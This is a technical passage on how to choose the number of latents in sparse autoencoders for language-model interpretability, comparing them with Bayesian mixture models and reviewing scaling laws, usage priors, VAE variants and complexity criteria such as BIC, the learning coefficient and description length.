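The main drawback is that the analyst has to choose n₀, and Miller and Dunson had no way to infer it from the data. For coin flips, ignoring a bias of about two percentage points means setting n₀ to 1/(2 × 0.02²), or 1,250. For mixtures, it is harder to say how non-normal a group may be before it counts as two. Once n is large, the estimated number of components depends on that judgement and no longer on the sample size.

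### Reconstruction error and width

SAEs show the same kind of gradual improvement. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the reconstruction error as a function of width J and the number k of active latents. With k = 32, their fitted coefficients give

$$\text{error}\approx 1.49\,J^{-0.163}+0.20,$$

where an error of 1 is what one would get by always predicting the average activation.

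| Width | Part that falls with width | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 10 million | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The last row is an extrapolation, since their widest SAE had 16 million latents. Halving the part that falls takes about 70 times as many latents. The exponent increases with k and is about 0.22 for k = 128. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found similar exponents, from 0.12 to 0.18, for SAEs trained on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise whole texts.

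Gao and colleagues hadn't expected the constant, but including it made the fit much better. They suggest that some of the activation might be unstructured noise. They also note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly with a latent for every direction, so the constant can't be a limit for all possible SAEs.

Both can be true if part of the error falls very slowly. For noise spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions and one active latent, Dalili and Mahdavi's bound on the number of latents, J, implies that the squared error falls no faster than about J^(−0.002). Doubling J would then reduce the error by at most 0.14%, which is too little to detect in practice.

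### The error that remains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted the best linear map from a model's activations to the SAE's error. They split the error into the part this map predicts and the rest, which they call nonlinear error. In a middle layer of each of two Gemma 2 models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs widened at a fixed L0. Nearly all the improvement came from the predictable part, so the missing features are probably there. In the other layers they examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width.

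A better search for the latent values, with the same dictionary and L0, cut the total error by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part, so the encoder is not the main cause of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are small, so the nonlinear error could still contain some ordinary features.

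The nonlinear error also affects the language model's predictions. When the model ran on the SAE's reconstruction with one part of the error added back, its predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

Curvature may be one reason that no finite number of parts is correct. A sum of a few fixed directions can follow a flat surface exactly, but it can only approximate a curved one. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) used 844 public SAEs to fit the relation between width and error separately for each of the 68 layers in two Gemma 2 models. Measures of the activations' geometry, such as their local dimension, predicted the width exponent (the rate at which error falls with width) better than a layer's depth did. In SAEs trained on 150 artificial surfaces, the number of dimensions determined how fast the error fell with width, and curvature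 determined how much error remained at the largest width.

There is less evidence about the constant in real models. Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, too few to fit a constant, so Zaher and colleagues could estimate it at only a few layers. At those layers, it followed the same pattern as on the artificial surfaces.

### Features that can absorb latents

A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface instead of lying along a single direction, like the circle for the days of the week. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath ask how many latents such features take up. They treat training as a division of J latents among features so as to minimise

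$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(J_i),\qquad \sum_i J_i=J.$$

Here p_i is how often feature i occurs, J_i is the number of latents it gets, and L_i is the loss on that feature alone.

A single latent can capture a feature with one direction and a fixed strength, so a second adds nothing. The best SAE with J latents therefore gives one to each of the J most common features. If the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+s)), the features left out contribute a loss proportional to J^(−s). A long list of increasingly rare features can thus produce a power law in width, even without curvature.

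Now suppose every feature is a manifold whose loss falls as J_i^(−b), so that another latent always helps a little. At the optimum, one more latent has to help equally wherever it goes, which makes p_i J_i^(−(1+b)) the same for every feature. Hence

$$J_i\;\propto\; i^{-(1+s)/(1+b)}.$$

The outcome depends on whether b is larger or smaller than s:

| | b larger than s | b smaller than s |
|---|---|---|
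| Features with at least one latent | Grow in proportion to J | Grow as J^((1+b)/(1+s)) |
| Loss | Falls as J^(−s) | Falls as J^(−b) |
| Where extra latents go | Mostly to new features | Mostly to common features that already have many |

Michaud and colleagues call the right-hand case pathological. With s = 0.5 and b = 0.05, making the autoencoder ten times wider yields only five times as many features, and at any large width about a third of the latents go to the most common feature alone.

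Even one manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and b was far below s, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. None of those latents would be dead or an exact copy of another, yet counting them would overstate the number of features represented more than thirtyfold. The loss follows a power law whether or not this happens, so the scaling law wouldn't reveal the problem.

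The model assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces. Absorption violates the first assumption and superposition violates the second, so the model's exact exponents may not hold for real SAEs.

### Which case describes real SAEs

Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on single artificial manifolds to measure b. On a circle, the loss could keep falling until the SAE had dozens of latents. On the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with b around 0.05. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each sign.

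The encoder probably explains the difference, because a ReLU latent can respond to only a narrow range of directions when all inputs have about the same length. Here, a latent that fires on an input of length 0.5 also fires on inputs of length 2 that point 75 degrees away from its direction. The ideal dictionary, with one latent per ray, would keep improving in both cases, so the early plateau comes from a limit of the encoder rather than from the loss.

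Real features seem to vary in strength, and Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument that manifolds don't cause pathological scaling. As further evidence, they estimated s by ranking the latents of public Gemma SAEs by firing frequency. Frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent between −0.57 and −0.74, which they take to mean that s is about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the exponent is −(1+s), so these values would make s negative. The paper appears to have left out the 1.

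A negative s would favour the benign case, because the common features wouldn't be common enough to dominate. However, the ranking is of latents rather than features. If an SAE divided a common feature among thousands of latents, the slope would look shallow because each latent would fire rarely.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for crowding, since many latents on one low-dimensional manifold should have nearly parallel directions. This was uncommon in the Gemma SAEs. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in the one SAE they examined closely, each of these neighbours was dead over 250 million tokens. They wonder whether training killed one of each pair to reduce L0. That would be the closest parallel so far to the emptying of a merged mixture component, and it fits the L0 penalty, which discourages copies that fire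 together. But it involves very few latents, and nobody has checked how they died.

In an SAE trained on Inception-v1, an image model, a meaningful fraction of latents had nearly parallel neighbours. The SAE's L1 penalty doesn't discourage copies, so the neighbours could be duplicates rather than parts of a manifold. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case describes real SAEs.

Later work suggests that real SAEs do something messier than either case. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish two ways to represent a manifold. A small group of latents can span its whole space, or latents can tile it, each covering one region. On artificial data, an intermediate k gave compact groups, a smaller k scattered each manifold across unrelated latents, and a larger k activated many redundant ones. On language models, Bhalla and colleagues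 found a mixture of the two, with some parts of a manifold divided more finely than necessary and others covered several times over. The number of latents per feature therefore depends on the analyst's choice of k as well as on the feature.

### A best number without a true one

An SAE is more like a misspecified mixture than a correctly specified one. In both an SAE and a misspecified mixture, extra parts stay in use because they reduce a real error, and the number in use doesn't measure how many features or groups exist. Bereska and colleagues compare the worry about ever wider dictionaries to the problem of measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter.

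But the mixture still has a best K for each sample size, because each component adds a penalty. If K is far above that value and α is small, the posterior should leave most of the excess components nearly empty, even though there is no K\*. The SAE loss has no such penalty for each latent. With c = 0, the growth formula gives no finite answer, and an ideal dictionary stops growing only when every residual is too small to justify another latent.

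Adding a penalty for each latent would create an optimal width. According to Gao and colleagues' formula with k = 32, adding one latent to an SAE with a million reduces the error by about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸. A researcher who stops at a million latents is in effect setting the penalty per latent at about that value.

A penalty per latent that shrinks as the amount of data grows, as the penalty per component does in a mixture, would not give a stable width. The error falls so slowly with J that the exponent 1/(1+a) is about 0.86, and ten times as much data would make the best SAE six to seven times as wide. The best width can stay fixed only if the penalty stops shrinking. Coarsening achieves this for mixtures by capping the effective sample size.

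## Sparse autoencoders with a prior that can prune

Bayesian averaging imposes the penalty that keeps a mixture from using every available component, and a prior on the mixture weights can strengthen that penalty. Standard SAE training has no such prior. Several probabilistic versions of the SAE include priors, but most of these are on a latent's value for a single input, which has no counterpart among the mixture weights.

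### Activations and usage

A prior on activations describes how large a latent's value is likely to be on one input. The L1 penalty already acts as one, because it equals the negative log of an exponential density, up to a constant. Such a prior treats every input separately, so the penalty for a given activation is the same whether the latent has fired on no other inputs or a million.

A prior on usage describes how often each latent fires across the whole data set. It gives each latent an unknown firing rate that all inputs share, as all data points in a mixture share the same weights. Only a prior of this kind can prune surplus latents the way a Dirichlet prior can prune surplus mixture components.

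Spike-and-slab coding looks like a prior on usage but usually isn't one. Solomon, Leburu and Chung (2026), in *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification*, use it in a network that recovers hidden quantities, such as CT images, from incomplete measurements. Under the prior, a latent is exactly zero with probability 1 − ρ (the spike) and otherwise comes from a standard normal distribution (the slab). If the encoder switches the latent on with probability ω, and gives it mean μ and standard deviation s when it is on, the loss increases by

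$$\frac{\omega}{2}\big(s^2+\mu^2-1-\log s^2\big)+\omega\log\frac{\omega}{\rho}+(1-\omega)\log\frac{1-\omega}{1-\rho}.$$

With ρ = 0.01, the penalty for a latent that is certainly on is log 100, or 4.6 nats (units of natural logarithm), plus a penalty for its value. The penalty for a latent that is certainly off is 0.01 nats. Training can adjust ρ, but all latents share it. The total penalty is therefore the same whether one latent fires on 1,000 inputs and another stays off, or two copies fire on 500 inputs each. The same is true of the L1 penalty.

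### A separate rate for each latent

The beta-Bernoulli prior replaces the common ρ with a rate π_j for each latent, and puts a prior on the rates:

$$\pi_j\sim\mathrm{Beta}(a/J,\,1),\qquad P(\text{latent } j \text{ fires on an input})=\pi_j.$$

The density of this beta distribution is proportional to π^(a/J − 1), and the density of a Dirichlet prior with concentration a/J raises each mixture weight to the same power. Unlike the weights, the rates don't have to sum to one, so each has its own beta distribution. Under this prior, the expected number of active latents per input is about a for any wide dictionary.

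If latent j has fired on m of the first n inputs, the probability that it fires on the next one is

$$\frac{m+a/J}{n+1+a/J}.$$

With 10,000 latents, a = 40 and a million inputs, a latent that has fired on 1% of the inputs has a 1% chance of firing on the next one, so the penalty for using it is 4.6 nats. A latent that has never fired has a chance of four in a billion, so its penalty is 19.3 nats. It must therefore improve the fit much more than the first latent to be worth using.

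The prior also favours emptying one of two copies. Suppose two copies take turns representing a rare feature. Under the prior, one copy's share of their combined rate follows a Beta(a/J, a/J) distribution. With a/J = 0.004, the probability that the less active copy has more than 1% of the combined use is only about 2%. The data determine only the combined rate, so the posterior still favours emptying one copy. Rousseau and Mengersen's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it concerns mixtures and not sums of directions, but the prior favours emptying a copy for the same reason as in a mixture.

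### The Indian buffet process

As J grows without limit, the beta-Bernoulli prior becomes the Indian buffet process, which Thomas Griffiths and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced in 2005. In their metaphor, inputs are customers and latents are dishes. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, with mean a. If m earlier customers have taken a dish, the i-th customer takes it with probability m/i. The i-th customer then tries a random number of new dishes, with mean a/i.

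After n customers, the expected number of dishes that anyone has tried is

$$a\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n\right)\approx a\,(\log n+0.58).$$

This process is the equivalent of the Dirichlet process for sums of parts rather than mixtures, and the number of parts in use again grows like log n. With a = 40, the prior expects about 300 latents in use after 1,000 inputs, 576 after a million and 852 after a billion. SAEs with an L0 near 40 often have tens of thousands of live latents, so the prior's tail seems too short for a language model with many rare features, although the data can override the prior. Versions of the process with more parameters let the number of latents grow as a power of n.

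In 2009 Mingyuan Zhou and colleagues used this approach in Bayesian dictionary learning to remove noise from images and fill in missing pixels. They gave each atom a beta-Bernoulli rate, set a generous maximum number of atoms and sampled from the posterior. The number of atoms still in use gave the dictionary size. The method also inferred the noise level, which helps with pruning because the model can treat small residuals as noise instead of fitting them with another atom.

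This work shows that the method finds a workable number of atoms, but it can't show that the number is the true one, because the true number for photographs is unknown. The method would also take a lot of compute on a language model. With 16,000 latents and a billion tokens, a simple sampler would make 16 trillion yes-or-no decisions in each pass over the data.

### How a variational autoencoder drops a latent

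A variational autoencoder (VAE) avoids sampling from the posterior by training an encoder to approximate it. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation s_j for every latent. Training draws the latent's value from that normal distribution, and the decoder reconstructs the input from the noisy values. The loss is the negative ELBO. With a standard normal prior, each latent contributes

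$$\tfrac12\big(s_j^2+\mu_j^2-1-\log s_j^2\big)$$

to the loss. This is zero only when μ_j = 0 and s_j = 1, so a latent that carries no information about the input is cheapest as pure noise.

For a linear decoder with direction w_j for latent j, the noise adds s_j²‖w_j‖² to the expected squared error. Training removes this error by shrinking w_j to zero. The latent has then dropped out, because its posterior has returned to the prior and it no longer affects the reconstruction of any input.

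A useful latent needs a small s_j. If the decoder assumes noise of variance γ in the data, s_j² shrinks in proportion to γ, and the latent adds about ½ log(1/γ) to the KL term for each input, or 4.6 nats at γ = 0.0001. Training therefore favors using as few latents as possible, and the VAE prunes surplus ones much as automatic relevance determination prunes the columns of a matrix.

However, all inputs share w_j. A latent that is pure noise on some inputs can't have a large w_j for the others, so a VAE tends to use the same latents on every input. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls this fixed sparsity. If the data come from three separate four-dimensional subspaces, a linear VAE keeps twelve latents and uses them all on every input, although each input needs only four. This is unsuitable for a language model because different tokens involve different features.

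### Switching latents off input by input

Lu and colleagues propose a small change, which they call VAEase. Before the decoder receives a latent's value, the model multiplies it by a gate:

$$\tilde z_j=(1-s_j)\,z_j.$$

The gate closes when the latent is pure noise on an input (s_j is about 1) and passes the value almost unchanged when the latent carries information (s_j is close to 0). The noise no longer reaches the decoder, so w_j can stay large for the inputs where the latent is informative.

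The paper's main theorem assumes that the data lie on several manifolds (flat or curved surfaces) whose dimensions r₁, r₂ and so on add up to no more than the number of latents. As γ goes to zero, the reconstruction error of the best solutions also goes to zero, and almost every point on manifold i has exactly r_i active latents. For some such data sets, an ordinary VAE can't achieve this.

The theorem gives the number of latents active on one input, but counting surplus latents requires the number active on at least one input. Suppose the data lie on a line through the origin. One latent could represent the whole line, or one could represent the positive half and another the negative half. Every point has one active latent in both cases. VAEase has no usage rates, so nothing in its prior favours the single latent.

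The condition on the number of latents also excludes much of the data SAEs are meant for. If any three of 20 features can occur together, each of the 1,140 possible triples forms its own three-dimensional subspace. The dimensions of these subspaces add up to 3,420, although 20 latents are enough to represent them all. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so VAEase might still work on such data without the theorem's guarantee.

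Lu and colleagues tested the method on two artificial data sets, one with three four-dimensional subspaces in 40 dimensions and the other with four curved manifolds in 100 dimensions. For each manifold, they averaged each latent's activity (s_j for the VAEs) over the manifold, then counted the latents that stood out as active.

| Method | Three subspaces | Four curved manifolds |
|---|---|---|
| True dimensions | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 10, 10 |
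| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |
| Ordinary VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |
| SAE with TopK | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |

On the subspaces, the TopK SAE could use only four latents per input, but its counts reach ten because it used different latents in different parts of a subspace. The counts are therefore closer to a measure of total use than the quantity in the theorem is. VAEase used nearly the same latents throughout each subspace. If the three subspaces share no directions, VAEase's linear decoder needs at least twelve latents, and its counts add up to thirteen. Any further latents were idle or nearly so, as pruning should leave them, although the threshold could have missed latents that were active on only a small part of a subspace.

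They also trained each method on 2.1 million activation vectors from a middle layer of a Pythia language model, with 512 dimensions each.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active latents per input |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| SAE with TopK | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had a 12% lower error than TopK with 25% fewer active latents per input, an average of 22.5. But that average could occur with 200 latents in use across the whole dataset or with many thousands, so the result is evidence of sparser descriptions but not of a smaller dictionary.

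Noise might also keep latents from getting stuck in local minima. Lu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case with one input and fixed perpendicular directions, the VAEase loss has a single minimum, apart from changes of sign, while an ordinary sparse loss in d dimensions can have 2^d. They don't extend the proof to training on many inputs with learned directions.

### Adding noise before TopK

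Combining a VAE with the TopK rule works much less well. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) tested whether noise would make a dictionary more general. A noisy latent can carry only limited information, so noise should first erase the fine distinctions between nearly identical latents, which would discourage near-copies.

They trained SAEs with 2,048 latents and k = 256 on activations from a one-layer language model, repeating each main configuration with 13 random seeds. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent, draws a noisy value, and then keeps the k values largest in magnitude.

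Public implementations of the method fix the variance at 1 and skip the sampling. The VAE's charge then reduces to

$$\tfrac12\sum_j\mu_j^2,$$

which is an ordinary L2 penalty. After Baker and Li matched five implementation details, such as the scale of the starting weights, this version and a TopK SAE with an L2 penalty differed by only 0.0003 in the share of variance explained.

The L2 penalty made latents fire more evenly, the opposite of what pruning would do. The average latent fired on 12.5% of tokens. In the plain TopK SAE, 75% of latents fired on less than 1.25% of tokens. With the L2 penalty, almost none fired that rarely, and only 18% fired on less than 6.25%. This is consistent with a squared penalty being smaller when copies share a feature, although evenly used latents need not be copies.

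When the network sampled its latents and learned their variances, the share of variance explained fell from 0.900 to 0.329. Removing the VAE's KL penalty from the loss raised it only to 0.351, so the prior caused about 4% of the drop and the sampling caused the rest.

TopK is sensitive to noise because the values near its cutoff are close together. In a trained SAE without noise, the median gap between the last latent kept and the first one dropped was 0.0001. The noise in the sampled models was 80 to 540 times that gap. When Baker and Li passed the same token through one of these models twice, the two selections shared about 50 of their 256 latents, compared with 32 for random selections. The decoder can't learn stable directions if the latents that represent a token keep changing.

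This is strong evidence against adding noise before a hard selection rule, but not against VAEase, which replaces the selection rule with a gate, or against a prior on usage, which these models lacked. The experiment also used only one width, so it can't show what would happen to surplus latents.

### Learned rates in a mean-field SAE

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, come closer to a usage prior and avoid sampling. In their model, BeFOND, each latent is either present or absent, and the length of its direction vector sets its strength. The mean-field approximation gives each latent its own probability of being present on an input, and a formula gives the expected reconstruction error. Instead of using an encoder, the model updates these probabilities over several rounds, lowering a latent's probability when another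 latent already accounts for the same part of the input.

Each latent also has a learned rate, which training moves towards the latent's average probability of being present. There is no further prior on the rates. Even so, learned rates should discourage copies. In a simple version of the model, a latent that is certainly present on a share f of inputs and certainly absent from the rest has an average cost of

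$$h(f)=f\log\frac1f+(1-f)\log\frac1{1-f}$$

per input. For f = 0.01 this is 0.056 nats. Two copies that take turns, at 0.005 each, cost 0.063 nats together. The difference is about log 2, or 0.69 nats, each time one of them fires. It is the price of specifying which copy fired.

An exact posterior would avoid most of this penalty by leaving open which copy is active. A mean-field approximation can't represent "one or the other but not both", so it does better with a single latent if the feature is strong enough to stand out from the noise. As in mixtures, the approximation prunes more aggressively than the exact posterior.

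The same penalty limits feature splitting. Replacing one latent with two more specific ones, each firing half as often, adds 0.69 nats to the penalty per firing. With a fixed noise variance σ², the split is worthwhile only if it lowers the squared error on those inputs by more than about 1.39σ² on average. More data would not make a poor split worthwhile, because the added penalty and the benefit grow at the same rate.

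A beta prior on the rates would add a one-off charge for each latent in use. For a rare latent that fires m times, it comes to about

$$\log\frac Ja+\tfrac12\log m-0.9.$$

With J = 10,000, a = 40 and m = 10,000, this is about 9 nats, compared with roughly 6,900 nats for dividing the latent's firings between two copies. The extra prior would therefore matter mostly for latents that fire only a few times.

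BeFOND differs from this simple version in three ways that weaken pruning. Each round of inference computes the charge from the previous round's probabilities, so the learned rates have less influence as the rounds go on. In the main synthetic experiment, the rates also cannot fall below 0.00001. Finally, the learning rule is designed to make rare latents learn as fast as common ones, which helps keep the rare ones in use.

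Vafaii and colleagues tested it on data from SynthSAEBench, giving every SAE one latent for each of the benchmark's 16,384 features. The recovery score measures how closely the learned directions match the true ones, and a perfect match scores 1. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Recovery | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.3 |
| Mean-field SAE with a standard optimiser | 0.784 | 570 |
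| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.651 | 149 |
| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 1,672 |

Every feature needed a latent, so none of the 570 dead latents in the other mean-field SAE was surplus. With 4,096 latents and 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, that SAE had about 1,650 dead latents and BeFOND had none. A variational objective doesn't guarantee that dead latents are unnecessary, just as a variational mixture can lose a real component that starts in a bad position.

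Vafaii and colleagues compared widths from 16,384 to 524,288 latents on the language model Gemma-2-2B. They measured how accurately the best single latent detected a concept, and how well editing latents changed one attribute, such as a city's country, without disturbing others.

| Width | BeFOND, detection | BeFOND, editing | Other mean-field SAE, detection | Other mean-field SAE, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
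| 16,384 | 77.1% | 0.786 | 76.1% | 0.696 |
| 65,536 | 77.6% | 0.814 | 75.7% | 0.733 |
| 131,072 | 78.5% | 0.816 | 75.4% | 0.734 |
| 524,288 | 78.9% | 0.827 | 75.1% | 0.685 |

BeFOND kept improving as it widened, so at least some of the added latents were probably useful. But the gains are modest for a dictionary 32 times as wide, and the detection test has more latents to choose from at larger widths. The training settings also changed with width, including the target length of the directions and, at the largest width, the strength of the prior. The other mean-field SAE became slightly worse at detection as it widened, which could mean that its extra latents were idle, redundant or badly trained. Neither score depends directly on how many latents are in use, so a dictionary of 524,288 latents could achieve the same results with most of them unused.

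## Criteria for choosing the width

Free energy lets an analyst compare mixtures of different sizes because it measures fit and complexity in the same units. An SAE's reconstruction error measures only fit, so a researcher choosing a width also needs to know how much another latent must reduce the error to justify adding it.

### A price per latent

One way to set that price is to treat the reconstruction error as Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of the D activation dimensions. If σ² is fixed in advance and every parameter counts fully, as in BIC, the free energy of an SAE with J latents is, up to a constant,

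$$F(J)\approx\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-\hat x_i\|^2+J\,\frac{2D+1}{2}\log n.$$

Each latent has D encoder weights, D decoder weights and one bias. With D = 4,096, that makes 8,193 parameters, which carry a penalty of about 85,000 nats for a billion tokens. A latent active on one token in 100,000 fires 10,000 times, so to offset the penalty it must improve the log-likelihood by an average of 8.5 nats per firing, which requires lowering the squared error by 17σ².

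This is easier than it sounds, because if σ² matches the SAE's average error, 17σ² is only 0.4% of the squared error on a typical token.

The rarer a latent is, the more it must reduce the error each time it fires to justify its inclusion. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) found that firing frequencies in public SAEs roughly follow a Zipf curve, which for GPT-2 is proportional to 1/(rank + 6.8). If the same curve held for a million latents with 32 active per token, the penalty per firing would be 0.03 nats for the 1,000th most common latent and 31 nats for the rarest. Even the rarest would offset its penalty by removing 1.5% of the error where it fires.

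The best width depends heavily on σ² and on how many independent observations the tokens provide. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so a billion tokens may carry only as much information as 100 million independent ones. The table applies the penalty to Gao and colleagues' fitted error curve for k = 32, as if the activations had 4,096 dimensions.

| Assumed noise, as a share of activation variance | Independent tokens | Best width |
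|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 billion | 19 million |
| 2% | 100 million | 2.9 million |
| 20% | 1 billion | 2.6 million |
| 20% | 100 million | 400,000 |

The 20% figure comes from counting the whole constant in the fitted curve as noise. If nine-tenths of that constant were structure that SAEs fail to capture, the correct figure would be 2%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the choice between them changes the answer about sevenfold. Estimating σ² from the residuals doesn't resolve this, because the estimate falls as the dictionary grows, which makes adding another latent look more worthwhile.

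The BIC penalty is also rough, because BIC ignores terms that don't grow with n, and here those terms are large. Only the tokens on which a latent fires carry information about its weights, so n should arguably be the number of those tokens, which is 10,000 for the latent above. That would lower its penalty from 8.5 to 3.8 nats per firing.

A more basic problem is that an autoencoder is given the input it is supposed to predict. With enough active latents it could copy every input perfectly, and the formula has no penalty for the latent values. Fixing k limits this but doesn't remove it, because specifying which 32 latents are active takes more information in a wider dictionary. At a width of a million, one more latent adds about 32,000 nats of this information over a billion tokens, more than a third of the penalty for its parameters.

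### The local learning coefficient

A researcher can estimate the local learning coefficient instead of counting parameters. This coefficient is λ for the region around one trained solution, w\*. As ε approaches 0, the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's shrinks like ε^λ. For a loss of w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, half the number of parameters. If the loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect, λ is 1/2.

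To estimate it, researchers start a noisy sampler at w\*, hold it nearby with a pull towards the starting point, and record how much the loss rises. With the likelihood raised to the power 1/log n, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{E[nL_n(w)]-nL_n(w^*)}{\log n}.$$

If the total loss rises by 48 on average with 1,000 data points, the estimate is about 7.

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model. Their network compresses six features into two dimensions and reconstructs them, and each input contains exactly one feature. In the solutions they classified, the represented features form the corners of a regular polygon.

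| Solution | Treatment of the sixth feature | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five corners | Ignored | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Five corners and a constant | Always predicted at its average value | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Six corners | Has its own direction | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The ignored feature resembles an empty mixture component. Its bias can take any negative value, and its direction vector can vary as long as it stays short. Representing the feature fixes three parameters, so λ rises by exactly 3/2, as it would in a regular model. The total penalty was lower than a regular model's only because the network ignored a feature. If SAEs behave similarly, 85,000 nats is a reasonable penalty for each distinct, active latent, and dead latents add no penalty.

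The free energy formula predicted that the posterior would switch from five corners to six at about 600 data points. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. They never saw this switch in ordinary training, even with 1,000 points. Some runs went from five corners to five corners plus a constant, which has the same λ as six corners but a higher loss. Training may therefore never find the solution that the free energy identifies as better.

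Redundancy can lower λ even when every hidden unit is in use. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) finds that a linear network passing 100 dimensions through r hidden units has λ = r(200 − r)/2. At r = 50, λ is 3,750, which is 25% less than half the parameter count (5,000), because the hidden units can be mixed in many ways without changing the output. A ReLU rules out most such mixing, so the reduction should be smaller in an SAE.

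A researcher could estimate λ for SAEs of several widths and see whether λ stops growing as width increases. Extra latents that stayed dead would add nothing to λ. Copies would add less than distinct latents, since activation can move between them without changing the loss. Nobody appears to have chosen an SAE's width this way. *Feature targeted LLC estimation distinguishes SAE features* applies the estimates to individual SAE features rather than to the choice of width.

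The computation is feasible. An SAE with a million latents in 4,096 dimensions has about 8 billion parameters, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that one estimate for a language model with 6.9 billion parameters took about 3.5 hours on a single H200 GPU. Interpreting the result is harder. The sampler in that paper multiplied the average loss by 30, whereas the formula above would use n/log n, or 48 million for a billion tokens. The sampler therefore explored much larger changes to the weights than the theory describes, so multiplying the estimate by log n might not give the right penalty. Chen and colleagues' estimates were negative for the most singular solutions, though they ranked the solutions correctly.

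### Description length

The minimum description length (MDL) principle selects the model that allows the shortest complete description of the data. That description has to include the latent values, so its length counts the bits needed to specify them, which the Gaussian formula omits.

Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, applied it to dictionaries for images. Their code has three parts:

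- The dictionary, with each number rounded to a precision of 1/√n. This costs (D/2) log n per atom, plus a term that is smaller for smooth atoms.
- The coefficients, meaning which atoms are active, their signs and their sizes.
- The remaining error, modelled as measurement noise plus a separate part for the model's own misfit.

The first part is the same penalty as for a regular model, but without the encoder's half of the parameters. For 4,096 dimensions and a billion data points, it is about 42,000 nats per atom. When encoding a series of image patches, the method also estimates a separate usage rate for each atom from the patches already encoded. Using an atom that has rarely fired therefore adds more to the code length, as it does under a beta-Bernoulli prior.

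Ramírez and Sapiro searched for the best dictionary size in two directions. The backward search starts with a large dictionary and removes the least-used atoms until the description stops getting shorter. The forward search starts with no atoms and adds them one at a time. They ran both on the same photograph, along with a faster forward search that trains only briefly after each addition.

| Search | Atoms chosen | Bits per pixel | Running time |
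|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 170 | 5.13 | 3,900 seconds |
| Forward | 34 | 5.19 | 800 seconds |
| Fast forward | 20 | 5.22 | 150 seconds |

The largest dictionary has more than eight times as many atoms as the smallest, but its description is less than 2% shorter. This is fine for compression, but the number of atoms is a nearly useless estimate of how many parts the image has, because it depends mostly on where the search starts.

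*Interpretability as Compression* brings the principle to SAEs. With B bits for each active latent's value, describing one input takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 J)$$

bits. A GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376, although the comparison flatters the SAE, which explains only 93% of the variance. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible 128-token text. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but a reader of the accompanying post couldn't reproduce the figure. It multiplies the two terms in the bracket, and adding them gives about 2,006. The very wide dictionary still loses, by much less.

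The paper leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary because a large data set spreads them over many inputs. This is safe for small dictionaries, but for 16 million latents in 4,096 dimensions and a billion tokens, Ramírez and Sapiro's code length for the dictionary comes to about 980 bits per token, as much as the bound gives for 32 active latents. The omitted term is also the one most like a mixture's penalty per component.

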